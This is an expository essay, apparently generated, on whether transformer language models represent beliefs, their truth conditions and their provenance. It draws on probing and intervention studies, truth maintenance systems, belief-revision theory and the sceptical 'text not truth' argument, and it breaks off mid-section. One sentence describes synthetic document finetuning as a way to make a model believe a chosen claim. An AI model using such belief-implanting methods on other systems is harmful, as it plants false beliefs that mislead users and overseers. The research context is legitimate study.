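# Whether transformers represent beliefs, what would make them true, and where they came from

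## What it means to represent a belief, its truth and its origin

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Most such models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. When asked for the capital of France, one of these models answers "Paris". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what underlies such an answer. Some argue that a good model of the world needs explicit structure linking each belief to whatever would make it true and to the causes and reasons behind it. Others think that transformers have no beliefs because they track only text. Still others think that training produces states that function as beliefs, and perhaps also states that function as records of whether those beliefs are true and where they came from, even though the network has no labelled place for any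 of them.

The model's correct answer about France shows that it carries information about the country, but not yet that it has a belief. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject as too simple the argument that the model knows Paris is the capital of France and must therefore believe it, since to know something is to believe it. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the dictionary and the snow carry this information without knowing anything.

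A language model might hold it as true that Paris is the capital of France, rather than only rating "Paris" a likely string. It might also represent what would make this true, which is a fact about a city and a state, and where the belief came from, such as encyclopedia articles in its training data or a line in the prompt. One of these can be present without another. Most people are certain that Paris is the capital but could not say where they learned it, and an archivist can file a claim with its full source without believing it.

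### Propositions, truth conditions and belief

A proposition is the content of a statement, and it can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" express the same proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a standard view on which propositions are structures made up of concepts. On a rival view, they are sets of possible worlds. On either view, a proposition has truth conditions, which specify how the world would have to be for it to be true.

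A state can have truth conditions without the system representing them as truth conditions. Chalmers allows that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees. That reading is true if the room is at 60 degrees, but nothing in the thermostat represents the connection between the reading and the room. So "representing what would make a belief true" can mean two things. In the modest sense, the model needs a state that is about a city, for example, and not just about its name. In the ambitious sense, the model also needs to represent the connection between that state and the city, so that it could work out what evidence would count for or against the belief. People who call for explicit structure usually want the ambitious kind.

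Belief is an attitude to a proposition, so identifying a belief requires knowing the attitude as well as the content. Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that record an AI's attitudes over time. He points out that a network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even if the network represents a complete proposition, that proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish belief from other attitudes by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

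The workable definition of belief for a machine is functional. A belief is a state in which the system treats a proposition as true, and which guides what the system later says and does. This definition does not require consciousness, and experimenters can look for such states, though whether language models have them is disputed.

Beliefs also differ in how long they last. A person can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, without actively judging it to be so. According to Chalmers, a neural network's lasting beliefs would lie in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, and its active judgments in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without being told in the prompt. A prompt about an imaginary France with its capital at Lyon may change the model's judgments for the length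 of a conversation without changing its weights. Researchers have to change the weights to change the lasting belief. One method, synthetic document finetuning, aims to make a model believe a chosen claim by training it further on generated documents that all presuppose the claim.

### Where a belief comes from

Provenance is where a belief came from and what supports it. For the answer "Paris" that could mean several things:

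- Context provenance is which text in the prompt, or which stored knowledge, produced the present answer. If a user pastes in a travel guide before asking, the answer may rest on the guide or on the weights.
- Training provenance is which training documents caused the model to hold the belief, and when.
- Inferential provenance is which other beliefs the system derived it from. A model might work out the capital from where the president and the ministries sit.

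Every belief has a causal history, whether or not anything represents that history. Something in the training data led the model to answer "Paris", and a researcher with complete training records might trace that answer to particular documents even if the model retained no usable information about them. The causes of a belief are also not always reasons to hold it. Ten thousand copies of one careless sentence could fix a belief firmly in the weights while giving it no more support than a single copy would.

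### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions for each token given the ones before:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To make a prediction, the network first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some normalisation, each layer does this:

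new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector for the current token, plus a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by a constant and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors using those weights and multiplies the result by another matrix. In "The capital of France is", attention can carry information from "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. During generation, the software stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and attention at later tokens reads from this cache. Apart from the words themselves,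 the cache is the only way the processing of earlier text can affect what comes later, so any running record of sources in the prompt would have to pass through it.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers have likened this to a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. A model could store part of its information about Paris in neurons that respond to a mention of the French capital and add a vector that makes "Paris" more probable. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

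*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model sees the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In the best-known form of fine-tuning, the second phase, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

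The transformer architecture has no dedicated component for beliefs or their sources. No field marks a stored claim as true, and the basic pre-training objective does not require the model to identify where a sentence came from. By contrast, truth maintenance systems, an older kind of AI program, store each belief with its supporting reasons. The lack of a dedicated component does not rule out a transformer learning to represent beliefs or sources during training. The architecture has no component for grammar either, yet researchers have recovered the depth of words in a parse tree from the hidden states of trained transformers. Finding out what a model has learned to represent therefore requires investigating the trained model as well as its architecture.

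### Explicit and implicit representation

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties explicitness to how much work a system must do to extract the information. A reader can get the number five directly from the numeral "5", but has to calculate it from "the fifth root of 3125". Explicitness therefore comes in degrees and depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can skip the calculation. Kirsh's strict criterion, extraction in constant time, may be too demanding, because longer sentences take longer to parse and so hardly any ordinary sentence would meet it.

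The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided representations differently, into explicit, implicit and tacit, as Spitzer (2016) recounts in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is physically present in the system, which can interpret and use it. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator is an example of tacit representation. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 because its engineers wired it to conform to arithmetic, not because it looks up a rule. A calculator that looked up sums in a table would be using explicit representations.

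A system can contain information tacitly, without stating it anywhere, and such information may not count as a belief. Dennett's example was a chess program. The designer of a rival program said of it that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated this explicitly. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how a program could come to play this way. Suppose that it considers its weaker pieces first, and that its scoring favours aggressive moves. Early in the game few moves by weaker pieces score well, so the program repeatedly goes on to consider the queen. The system in a sense contains information about the queen, but Cummins does not call it a belief, because a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to evaluation against evidence. Spitzer counts tacit representations as genuine, but says they represent know-how.

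This makes the Paris example hard to classify, because it looks like a case of knowing *that* something is so. Someone who agrees with Cummins could say that a network with only a disposition to answer "Paris" has a skill and no belief. An opponent could reply that if the disposition is broad enough for the network to use the claim in travel advice and arguments about French politics, it already does what a premise does. The disagreement therefore depends on how widely the information is available within the system, which experiments can partly test.

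Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, applies Dennett's point to neural networks. A network might move its knights correctly without any single direction in its activations that represents the rule for how they move. Some knowledge must be implicit in this way, because representing the chessboard internally doesn't determine how the network chooses a move.

These definitions adapt what is useful in Kirsh and Dennett to transformers. An explicit representation is information held in a separable state that many later computations read in the same way. An implicit representation is information that can be recovered from a system, or that shapes its behaviour, without such a state. "Implicit" here covers both what Dennett calls implicit and what he calls tacit. A direction in the residual stream that emerged in training would count as explicit if enough of the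 network relied on it, even though engineers didn't put it there.

### Decodable, used, shared

Evidence that a model represents something comes in three grades. At the lowest, the information is decodable, which means an outside observer can recover it from the model's internal states. At the second, the model also uses the information, so changing the state changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the content. Only the highest grade amounts to explicit representation. At this grade the state is also shared, which means it is separable from the rest of the model's internal state and many later computations use it.

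Decodability is cheap, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why. A state R carries information about a feature z when knowing z makes R less surprising on average, or in symbols when

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

where H is entropy, a measure of average surprise. Almost everything passes this test. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink that the printer had in stock. It represents the streets because someone navigates by it, in a way that depends on what it shows. Mopping up milk with it would not count. Yetman therefore adds conditions: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour.

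The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, they collect true and false statements, run each one through the model and record the activation vector at some layer, often at the last token. The probe predicts from this vector alone whether the statement is true. A linear probe computes *w·x + b*, where *x* is the recorded vector, and outputs "true" when the result is positive. If it also classifies new statements accurately, *w* is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

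Kirsh's measure shows an advantage of simple probes. A powerful classifier might extract the information itself, leading researchers to wrongly attribute the result to the model. Even a simple probe can succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, in which researchers assign random labels to words and test whether the probe learns those too.

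A probe that passes may still have found the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that test statements have to be settled and unambiguous, and among such statements truth correlates with being easy to verify online, or with being what most Westerners believe, so a probe could be detecting either of those instead. It could also have found the right property in a place where the model doesn't use it. Checking this requires an intervention, which means changing an internal state, by copying, deleting or adding a vector, to see what it causes.

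Chalmers describes two well-known cases. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J, a language model, a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, and corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer output "Paris". They then copied the original activations back in, a few at a time, to find which ones restored the answer. Apart from those just before the output, some activations in a middle layer had the largest effect. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could predict from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they edited the activations from black to white, the network's moves fit a white piece on that square. The edit is good evidence that the network uses this information, which the probe alone could not show.

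Removing information from a model can show that the model does not use it, even if a probe can recover it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover depth, distance, and which open bracket was due to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the bracket due to close next made performance collapse. Removing directions and blocking attention are different kinds of intervention, so their effects are not perfectly comparable, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance is hard to explain if the models relied on those directions.

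Truth probes have the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks an existing truth probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, few of them active at once. The features most closely aligned with the probe often did not drive the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how they activate as well as by their alignment flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

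A failed probe also proves little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, probes could recover almost nothing about the count from some middle-layer states, even though swapping those states changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but swapping states had no effect.

It is harder to test whether a model uses its representation of a belief than its representation of something like grammar. If researchers edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it had predicted "are". Herrmann and Levinstein say that the right effect of editing a belief depends on what else the system is doing, since true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. They suggest looking at practical questions. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep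 people dry" towards falsehood and then ask what to take out in the rain, a model that uses the state should stop recommending the umbrella.

Another proposed criterion is uniformity, meaning that one decoding method should work across different subjects. Uniformity is relevant to whether different answers share a state, but it doesn't quite establish this, because researchers might be able to decode a uniform format that the model doesn't use. A direct test would be to change one internal state from Paris to Lyon, then ask the model which city a lobbyist should fly to, where the French ministries are, and whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true. The edit should leave other facts about France unchanged; otherwise it may only have damaged something that all the answers need. If this single edit changes all the answers to fit Lyon, they share a state. If each answer needs its own edit,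 the model may still get them all right, but through separate mechanisms.

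## The case for explicit records of reasons

Jon Doyle published an early and influential truth maintenance system in 1979. The name overstates what the program does, because the program has no access to truth and does not interpret the statements it stores. It only keeps its beliefs in line with the reasons recorded for them. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) uses the more accurate name "reason maintenance system" and describes a simplified version.

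### How a truth maintenance system works

The program has a node for each belief. A node is IN if the program currently holds the belief and OUT if it does not. OUT does not mean false, since the program may hold neither a claim nor its negation. The program also stores reasons, or justifications, which have the form

(I, O, c)

Here I and O are lists of nodes, and the node c is the conclusion. The program must mark c IN whenever every node in I is IN and every node in O is OUT. The list O makes assumptions possible, because it lets a belief depend on the absence of another belief. A premise has a reason in which both lists are empty, so it is always IN.

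Suppose a travel program of this kind has four nodes:

- G: The guidebook lists the museum as open on Mondays.
- U: The guidebook is out of date.
- M: The museum is open on Mondays.
- V: Monday is a good day to visit.

The program has three reasons. It holds G as a premise, written ({ }, { }, G). It believes M because of G, provided that U is OUT, written ({G}, {U}, M). It believes V because of M, written ({M}, { }, V). Nothing supports U, so U is OUT, and G, M and V are IN.

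The user then notices that the guidebook is twenty years old and enters U as a premise. The reason for M no longer applies, so M goes OUT, and so does V, which depends on M. G stays IN because the guidebook still lists Monday opening. Later the user finds that the museum's website also lists Monday opening, which gives the program a second, independent reason for M.

| Belief | At the start | Guidebook out of date | Website confirms |
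|---|---|---|---|
| G: guidebook lists Monday opening | IN | IN | IN |
| U: guidebook is out of date | OUT | IN | IN |
| M: museum is open on Mondays | IN | OUT | IN |
| V: Monday is a good day to visit | IN | OUT | IN |

V comes back without any new reasoning, because the program kept the link from M to V on file while both were OUT.

Support also can't be circular. If two websites are each the only reason to believe the other, both stay OUT until something else supports one of them.

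The records also help resolve contradictions. The program cannot recognise a contradiction by itself, so the larger reasoning system has to flag it. A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then follows the reasons back to the assumptions behind the conflict and defeats one of them. If a visitor had found the museum shut on a Monday before anyone checked the guidebook's date, the procedure would have traced M to the assumption that the guidebook was current and added a reason to believe U.

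Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) imagines a database containing four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements has to be given up, and dropping any one of them would restore consistency.

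### Causes and truth

A truth maintenance system links beliefs to other beliefs. The demand for explicit structure also includes a link between a belief and whatever makes it true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed such a link in 1967 in his causal theory of knowing. On this theory, a person knows a fact only if the fact itself is causally connected, in an appropriate way, to the person's believing it. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true and sensible belief, but does not know the time, because the actual time had no part in producing the reading.

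Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, amends the theory by replacing "cause" with "because", so that causal connections become one kind of explanatory connection. He also requires that no evidence undermine the conclusion. The amendment helps with general facts. The fact that all copper conducts electricity does not cause a belief the way a fire causes someone to believe there is a fire, but it can still help explain the belief.

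Neither version requires the knower to store a record of the connection. Goldman's example is someone who knows that Lincoln was born in 1809 but has forgotten the encyclopedia where they learned it. The causal chain through the encyclopedia still exists, and Goldman thinks that is enough for knowledge. So the theory supports the claim that a belief's origin matters to its quality, but not the claim that the believer must represent that origin.

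The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody can compare a belief with reality directly. To call one of your own beliefs true, you compare your model of the belief with your model of the world. Psychologists test a simple form of the ability to model beliefs separately from the world with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under about four say that Sally will look in the box, because they model where the marble is but not where Sally thinks it is.

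Yudkowsky concedes that the concept of truth is of little use in single cases. "The sky is blue, and that's true" adds almost nothing to "the sky is blue", and a machine could predict blue, see black, and correct itself without ever using the concept. The concept becomes useful for general lessons about which ways of forming beliefs produce accurate ones, such as a lesson that claims from a certain newspaper usually turn out false. A system can apply that lesson to tomorrow's newspaper without any records, but to apply it to beliefs it already has, it needs to know which of them came from that newspaper. This seems to be the best argument for recording where beliefs came from.

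### Ten reports, or one report ten times

Suppose that a source asserts X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, and that the odds on X start out even. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × P(report | X) / P(report | not X) = 1 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 8/3

One report therefore gives odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of about 73%. If ten such sources report X independently, each multiplies the odds by 8/3 again:

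(8/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18,000

Now suppose that only one source investigated, and nine others copied its report word for word. Given the original, each copy was certain to appear whether X was true or false, so the copies leave the odds at 8 to 3. A reader who took the copies for independent reports would overstate the odds nearly seven thousandfold, and the ten texts could be identical whether the sources investigated independently or copied.

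Even a slight suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the ten reports are independent and a 1% chance that nine are copies, whether or not X is true. The odds are then

(0.99 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.8) / (0.99 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 38

or 38 to 1, down from 18,000. Ten independent sources would all wrongly assert X about six times in a million, while a single wrong source with nine copyists does so three times in ten. If X is false and ten reports agree on it anyway, copying is much the likelier explanation. A system that learns from a large collection of text, where people constantly repeat each other, needs to know something about who copied whom before it can treat agreement as evidence.

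### When a source loses its credit

Provenance also matters after a belief has formed. Suppose a system believes X because Alice reported it, and believes an unrelated claim Y because Bob reported it. Alice and Bob both have the reliability described above, so the system gives X and Y the same probability, 8/11. It then learns that Alice flipped a coin to decide what to say. Her report was equally likely whether X was true or false, so the probability of X should return to 1/2, while the probability of Y should stay at 8/11.

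| | Before the news | After the news about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| X, from Alice | 8/11 | 1/2 |
| Y, from Bob | 8/11 | 8/11 |

If the system had kept only the number 8/11 for each claim, it could not make this change. Because X and Y have the same number, any rule that uses only that number and the news about Alice would give both claims the same new value, and at least one of them would be wrong. A truth direction that recorded only how strongly a model accepts a claim would have the same limitation.

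This kind of change is common. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a measuring instrument that turns out to be faulty. The reasons for believing its readings are gone, even though nothing has contradicted the readings and some may be accurate. Gärdenfors calls giving up such a belief a contraction, and distinguishes it from a revision, which takes in new evidence against what one believed.

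### Information or format

The Alice example proves that the system must hold more than one number per claim, but not that it must hold a list of sources. A probabilistic system could store a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of X, Y, the two reports and Alice's honesty. This distribution implies that X has probability 8/11 if an honest Alice reported it and 1/2 if she flipped a coin. Learning that she flipped a coin therefore lowers the probability of X and leaves that of Y unchanged, even though no entry in the distribution is labelled "source".

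However, a full joint distribution is impractical, because 30 yes-or-no variables require about a billion numbers. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a similar objection to updating by probabilities in general. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman thought the method would need starting probabilities for more combinations of propositions than anyone could hold in their head. The usual way to reduce the number of probabilities is to store only which variables depend directly on which others, and that begins to look like a record of reasons again.

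A neural network could instead represent the provenance of X implicitly. Training might dispose it to doubt X when a prompt discredits Alice, without giving it a separable state for "X came from Alice". That disposition would be enough to handle this case, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models actually withdraw conclusions that have lost their support.

An explicit record would still be more general. The travel program applies one procedure to every source, including one that nobody had doubted before. A network with many separate dispositions might handle familiar cases, such as a notorious tabloid, but fail on a textbook that turns out to contain an error. This is a reason to expect explicit records to be more dependable, though it doesn't show that nothing else could be as dependable. It also helps explain the interest in designs such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed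 Scientist AI, which would keep "someone wrote X" separate from "X".

### Harman's objection

Harman opposed the view, which he called the foundations theory, that people should keep track of their justifications and drop any belief that no longer has one. Feldman attributes two objections to Harman. The first is that people generally cannot remember their justifications, so the theory implies that they should abandon most of what they believe. The second is that people should not try to remember them, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they don't need.

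Harman preferred a coherence theory, which assesses a belief by how well it fits with everything else the person believes, regardless of where it came from. On his version, people may keep a belief even after forgetting their reasons for it, until they positively believe that those reasons were no good. This is a form of doxastic conservatism, a family of views on which people should not revise beliefs without good reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* also observes that people often lose track of why they believe things. G. E. Moore had remarked long before that we know many things for which we must once have had evidence, without knowing what the evidence was (quoted in Johnson 1988, *Gilbert Harman Change in View*).

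Psychologists have studied how people forget sources and how they keep beliefs after the support for them is gone. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles and attributed them to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy attribution changed more opinions at first, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared. When Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the source in a similar experiment in 1953, the difference came back. Later attempts to reproduce this "sleeper effect" had mixed results. If the effect is real, people still had the information about the source but had stopped using it until someone reminded them.

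In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The experimenters then explained that the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did.

Harman took findings like these as evidence that people do not track how their beliefs support each other. His example is Karen, a student who gets the results of an aptitude test, forms beliefs about her talents, and later hears that the results were somebody else's. Johnson doubts that such cases support Harman's conclusion. Karen might keep her beliefs because she thinks the person correcting her is lying, rather than because she has lost track of her reasons.

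*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) uses Harman's own rule to argue against him. Someone who learns in a debriefing that the evidence was bogus now positively believes that the reasons for the conclusion were no good. So under the coherence theory, too, that person should give up the conclusion.

This objection seems right. Karen can apply Harman's rule only if she still connects her beliefs about her talents with the test. On the day of the correction she probably does. If the letter arrives ten years later, she may read it, believe it, and still not change her opinion of her musical ability. She would not be violating Harman's rule, but her opinion would still rest on a stranger's score. The rule may be fair to forgetful people, but their beliefs would have been more accurate if they had kept a record of their reasons.

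Feldman suggests a substitute for the full record. He could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately. That gave him a current reason to believe Cuomo was governor. He thinks a belief that next Sunday will be sunny would be unjustified if he had no forecast to support it and no such track record. In effect, this is provenance by topic, which needs far less storage than provenance by source but would not help with the news about Alice unless everything she reported fell under one topic.

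### Whether an ordering of beliefs can replace reasons

The coherence theory has a standard mathematical form called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It models a belief state as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences logically imply. When a belief has to be given up, the theory calls for as small a change as possible. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) includes among the criticisms of the model that it has no internal way to mark where a belief came from. The set does not distinguish derived beliefs from underived ones.

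An example that Gärdenfors used, about a man called Oscar and his hat, shows what is missing. Compare two short lists of explicit beliefs:

- It is raining. Oscar is wearing his hat.
- It is raining. If it is raining, Oscar is wearing his hat.

The two lists have the same logical consequences, so AGM treats them as one belief state. But if the believer withdraws "it is raining", the first list still includes the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat, while the second no longer gives any reason to think so. This is the same problem as with the discredited source, but in logic instead of probability.

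Gärdenfors answered that AGM also includes epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of sentences by how reluctant the believer is to give them up. Someone who believes that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat also accepts two weaker sentences, though only as trivial consequences of those beliefs: "if it is not raining, Oscar wears his hat" and "if it is not raining, Oscar does not wear his hat". Together they imply that it is raining, so giving up the belief in rain means giving up at least one of them. The hat belief survives if the first is more entrenched and is lost if the second is. The ranking can thus capture the fact that rain was the only reason for the hat belief without stating it. Gärdenfors concluded that separate records of reasons are unnecessary.

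Doyle replies that nobody has worked out how to recover reasons from the ranking in general. The best definition available to him counted one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first meant losing the second. Under this definition, independent reasons for the same conclusion don't count, because giving up any one of them leaves the others to support it. If ten reporters independently said X, none of their reports would be a reason to believe X. The definition also lets beliefs support each other in a circle, and it cannot represent a reason that is recorded but currently inactive, like the link from M to V while the guidebook was in doubt.

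Other critics saw a more general problem than one bad definition. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that no account of revision can work from the set of beliefs and their logical relations alone; it must also refer to the arguments behind the beliefs. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four ideas usually associated with coherence are incompatible with logically closed belief sets, and traces the incompatibility to the fact that such sets don't distinguish derived from underived beliefs.

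However, del Val (1994) proves in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. This is the best formal support for the view that explicit records are optional, since it means we can't tell from the pattern of revisions which kind of theory is at work. The proof doesn't show how much work each approach takes in practice.

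### The cost of keeping records

Gärdenfors thought tracking the sources of beliefs took far more work than it was worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared this work with that of the alternative, revising beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ranking. When no reason depends on the absence of a belief, updating a truth maintenance system takes at worst time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. When some reasons do, the worst case is exponential. Revising by a fixed ranking is also exponential at worst, and the ranking itself has to change as new reasons come in. Doyle admits that he cannot calculate how much work updating the ranking takes, but he argues that if it really captures everything in the reasons, keeping it current should take roughly as much work as keeping the reasons current.

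Explicit records also have drawbacks. *Theoretical Foundations for Belief Revision* criticises systems that store only the immediate parents of each proposition, because these systems can consider only one situation at a time and need a lot of computation to switch to another.

Doyle accepts that people rarely remember their reasons, but he sees no need for a machine to imitate them in this. People might well prefer a program that reasons differently if it does better than they do. He also separates recording reasons from dropping every belief whose reasons have lapsed, two ideas that Harman had joined. A system can do the first without the second, and it can consult its records only when convenient. It can even adopt Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a standing reason to persist unless something has directly challenged it. This answers the worry that a system that records reasons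 would have to abandon most of its beliefs. The clutter objection has less force against a computer than against a person, though a model that learned one fact from thousands of documents would still need some way to compress its record of those sources.

Later methods for repeated belief revision differ in how much they record about how the current beliefs came about. In a classification that Almeida and Casals describe, some methods keep none of this history, some keep all of it, and most keep enough to guide later changes but too little to restore an earlier state. They also describe methods that drop AGM's rule that new information is always accepted, so that a system can reject a claim from a source it has reason to distrust.

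## The case that transformers track text and not truth

A record of reasons is only useful to a system that has beliefs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models have any. They write that these models "do not track truth conditions or causal structure", only which words tend to occur together and follow one another. Their argument has four steps:

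- An answer is a random path. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues picture this as a walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose edges carry the probabilities.
- Nothing in the procedure aims at truth. Training rewards the prediction of text. Settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, change the likely paths without requiring any of them to be true.
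- Nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones, since both come from the same distribution.
- Scale doesn't change this. More data and more parameters only give better estimates of the same probabilities.

On this view, a model produces true and false answers in the same way, so a false answer is not a malfunction. A model that names Paris as the capital of France is right because the likely words happened to match the facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "Epistemia" when plausible wording replaces the weighing of evidence. They think it persists even when every answer is correct, because nobody has evaluated the conclusion the user receives.

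That warning could be sound even if the account of the model is wrong. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) accepts the warning but rejects the comparison behind it. The comparison includes the human's senses, colleagues, archives and institutions, but leaves out the tools the model can use and the people who check its output. Individual people also mistake correlations for causes and are overconfident. Science corrects many of these errors through replication and review, which are processes outside any individual's mind.

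### What the random walk leaves out

Describing an answer as a random path is accurate, but the description fits any system that emits tokens. The travel program in the previous section could print "The museum is open on Mondays" whenever its node for that belief is IN. Each printed word is a draw from a distribution in which one word has probability 1, so the program also walks on a graph of words, even though it keeps an explicit reason for what it prints. The description also fits a person answering quiz questions by text message.

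The graph also hides most of the work. If fixed edges connected the tokens, a model would continue "The capital of France is" and "The weather today is" in the same way, because both end in "is". Transformers don't do this, which is why Cabitza and Colombo call the metaphor "insufficiently discriminating". The formula that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give does make each draw depend on the whole text so far:

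wₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | w₁, …, wₜ)

They call the result a Markov process, meaning one in which the next state depends only on the current state. But every process is a Markov process if its current state includes its entire history. A model also couldn't look up the probabilities, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰, possible texts of a thousand tokens. It has to compute them, and the dispute is about what it represents while doing so.

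### What a model can learn from prediction

In pre-training, the quantity that the algorithm reduces is

L = − Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The pretraining objective rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If a document gives the capital of France as Lyon, the model does better on that document by making "Lyon" more probable. The sceptics are right about this objective, but their case is weaker for later training, in which developers often reward a model for getting mathematics problems right or writing code that passes tests.

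Even in pre-training, though, the objective doesn't determine what the model learns in order to meet it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text about it, as knowing some physics would help predict a physics textbook. One of their examples is the Othello network from the first section. The probe for the squares had an error rate of only 1.7%, although the network was trained only on lists of moves. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the network played those games just as well. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge a finding that the network may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

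This reply shows that a model could learn to represent truth, but not that any model has. Representing the truth helps a model predict text only where the truth affects what people write. When a model has to predict posts on a flat-earth forum, for example, it needs to represent what the members say, and representing the actual shape of the earth will help it less.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that scaling refines an approximation without changing the underlying computation has a similar gap. A network can change its computation completely while its objective stays the same, as Neel Nanda and colleagues found in an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. They trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first it memorised answers, scoring 100% on the sums in its training data and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through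 the data, it also scored well on new sums. It had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them there, and it had removed the components that stored memorised answers.

The experiment varied training length, not network size, so it is only indirect evidence about scale. Capitals also differ from sums because no rule leads from "France" to "Paris", so a network has to memorise that pair however well it understands capitals.

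### Whether anything inside separates true from false

This step holds for the software that draws the tokens. It receives a list of probabilities, perhaps 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "Lyon", and nothing in the list marks either one as true. A description of sampling can't show whether the step also holds for the network's layers, which produce those probabilities. That is an empirical question, and researchers have looked for truth directions in the layers, with disputed results.

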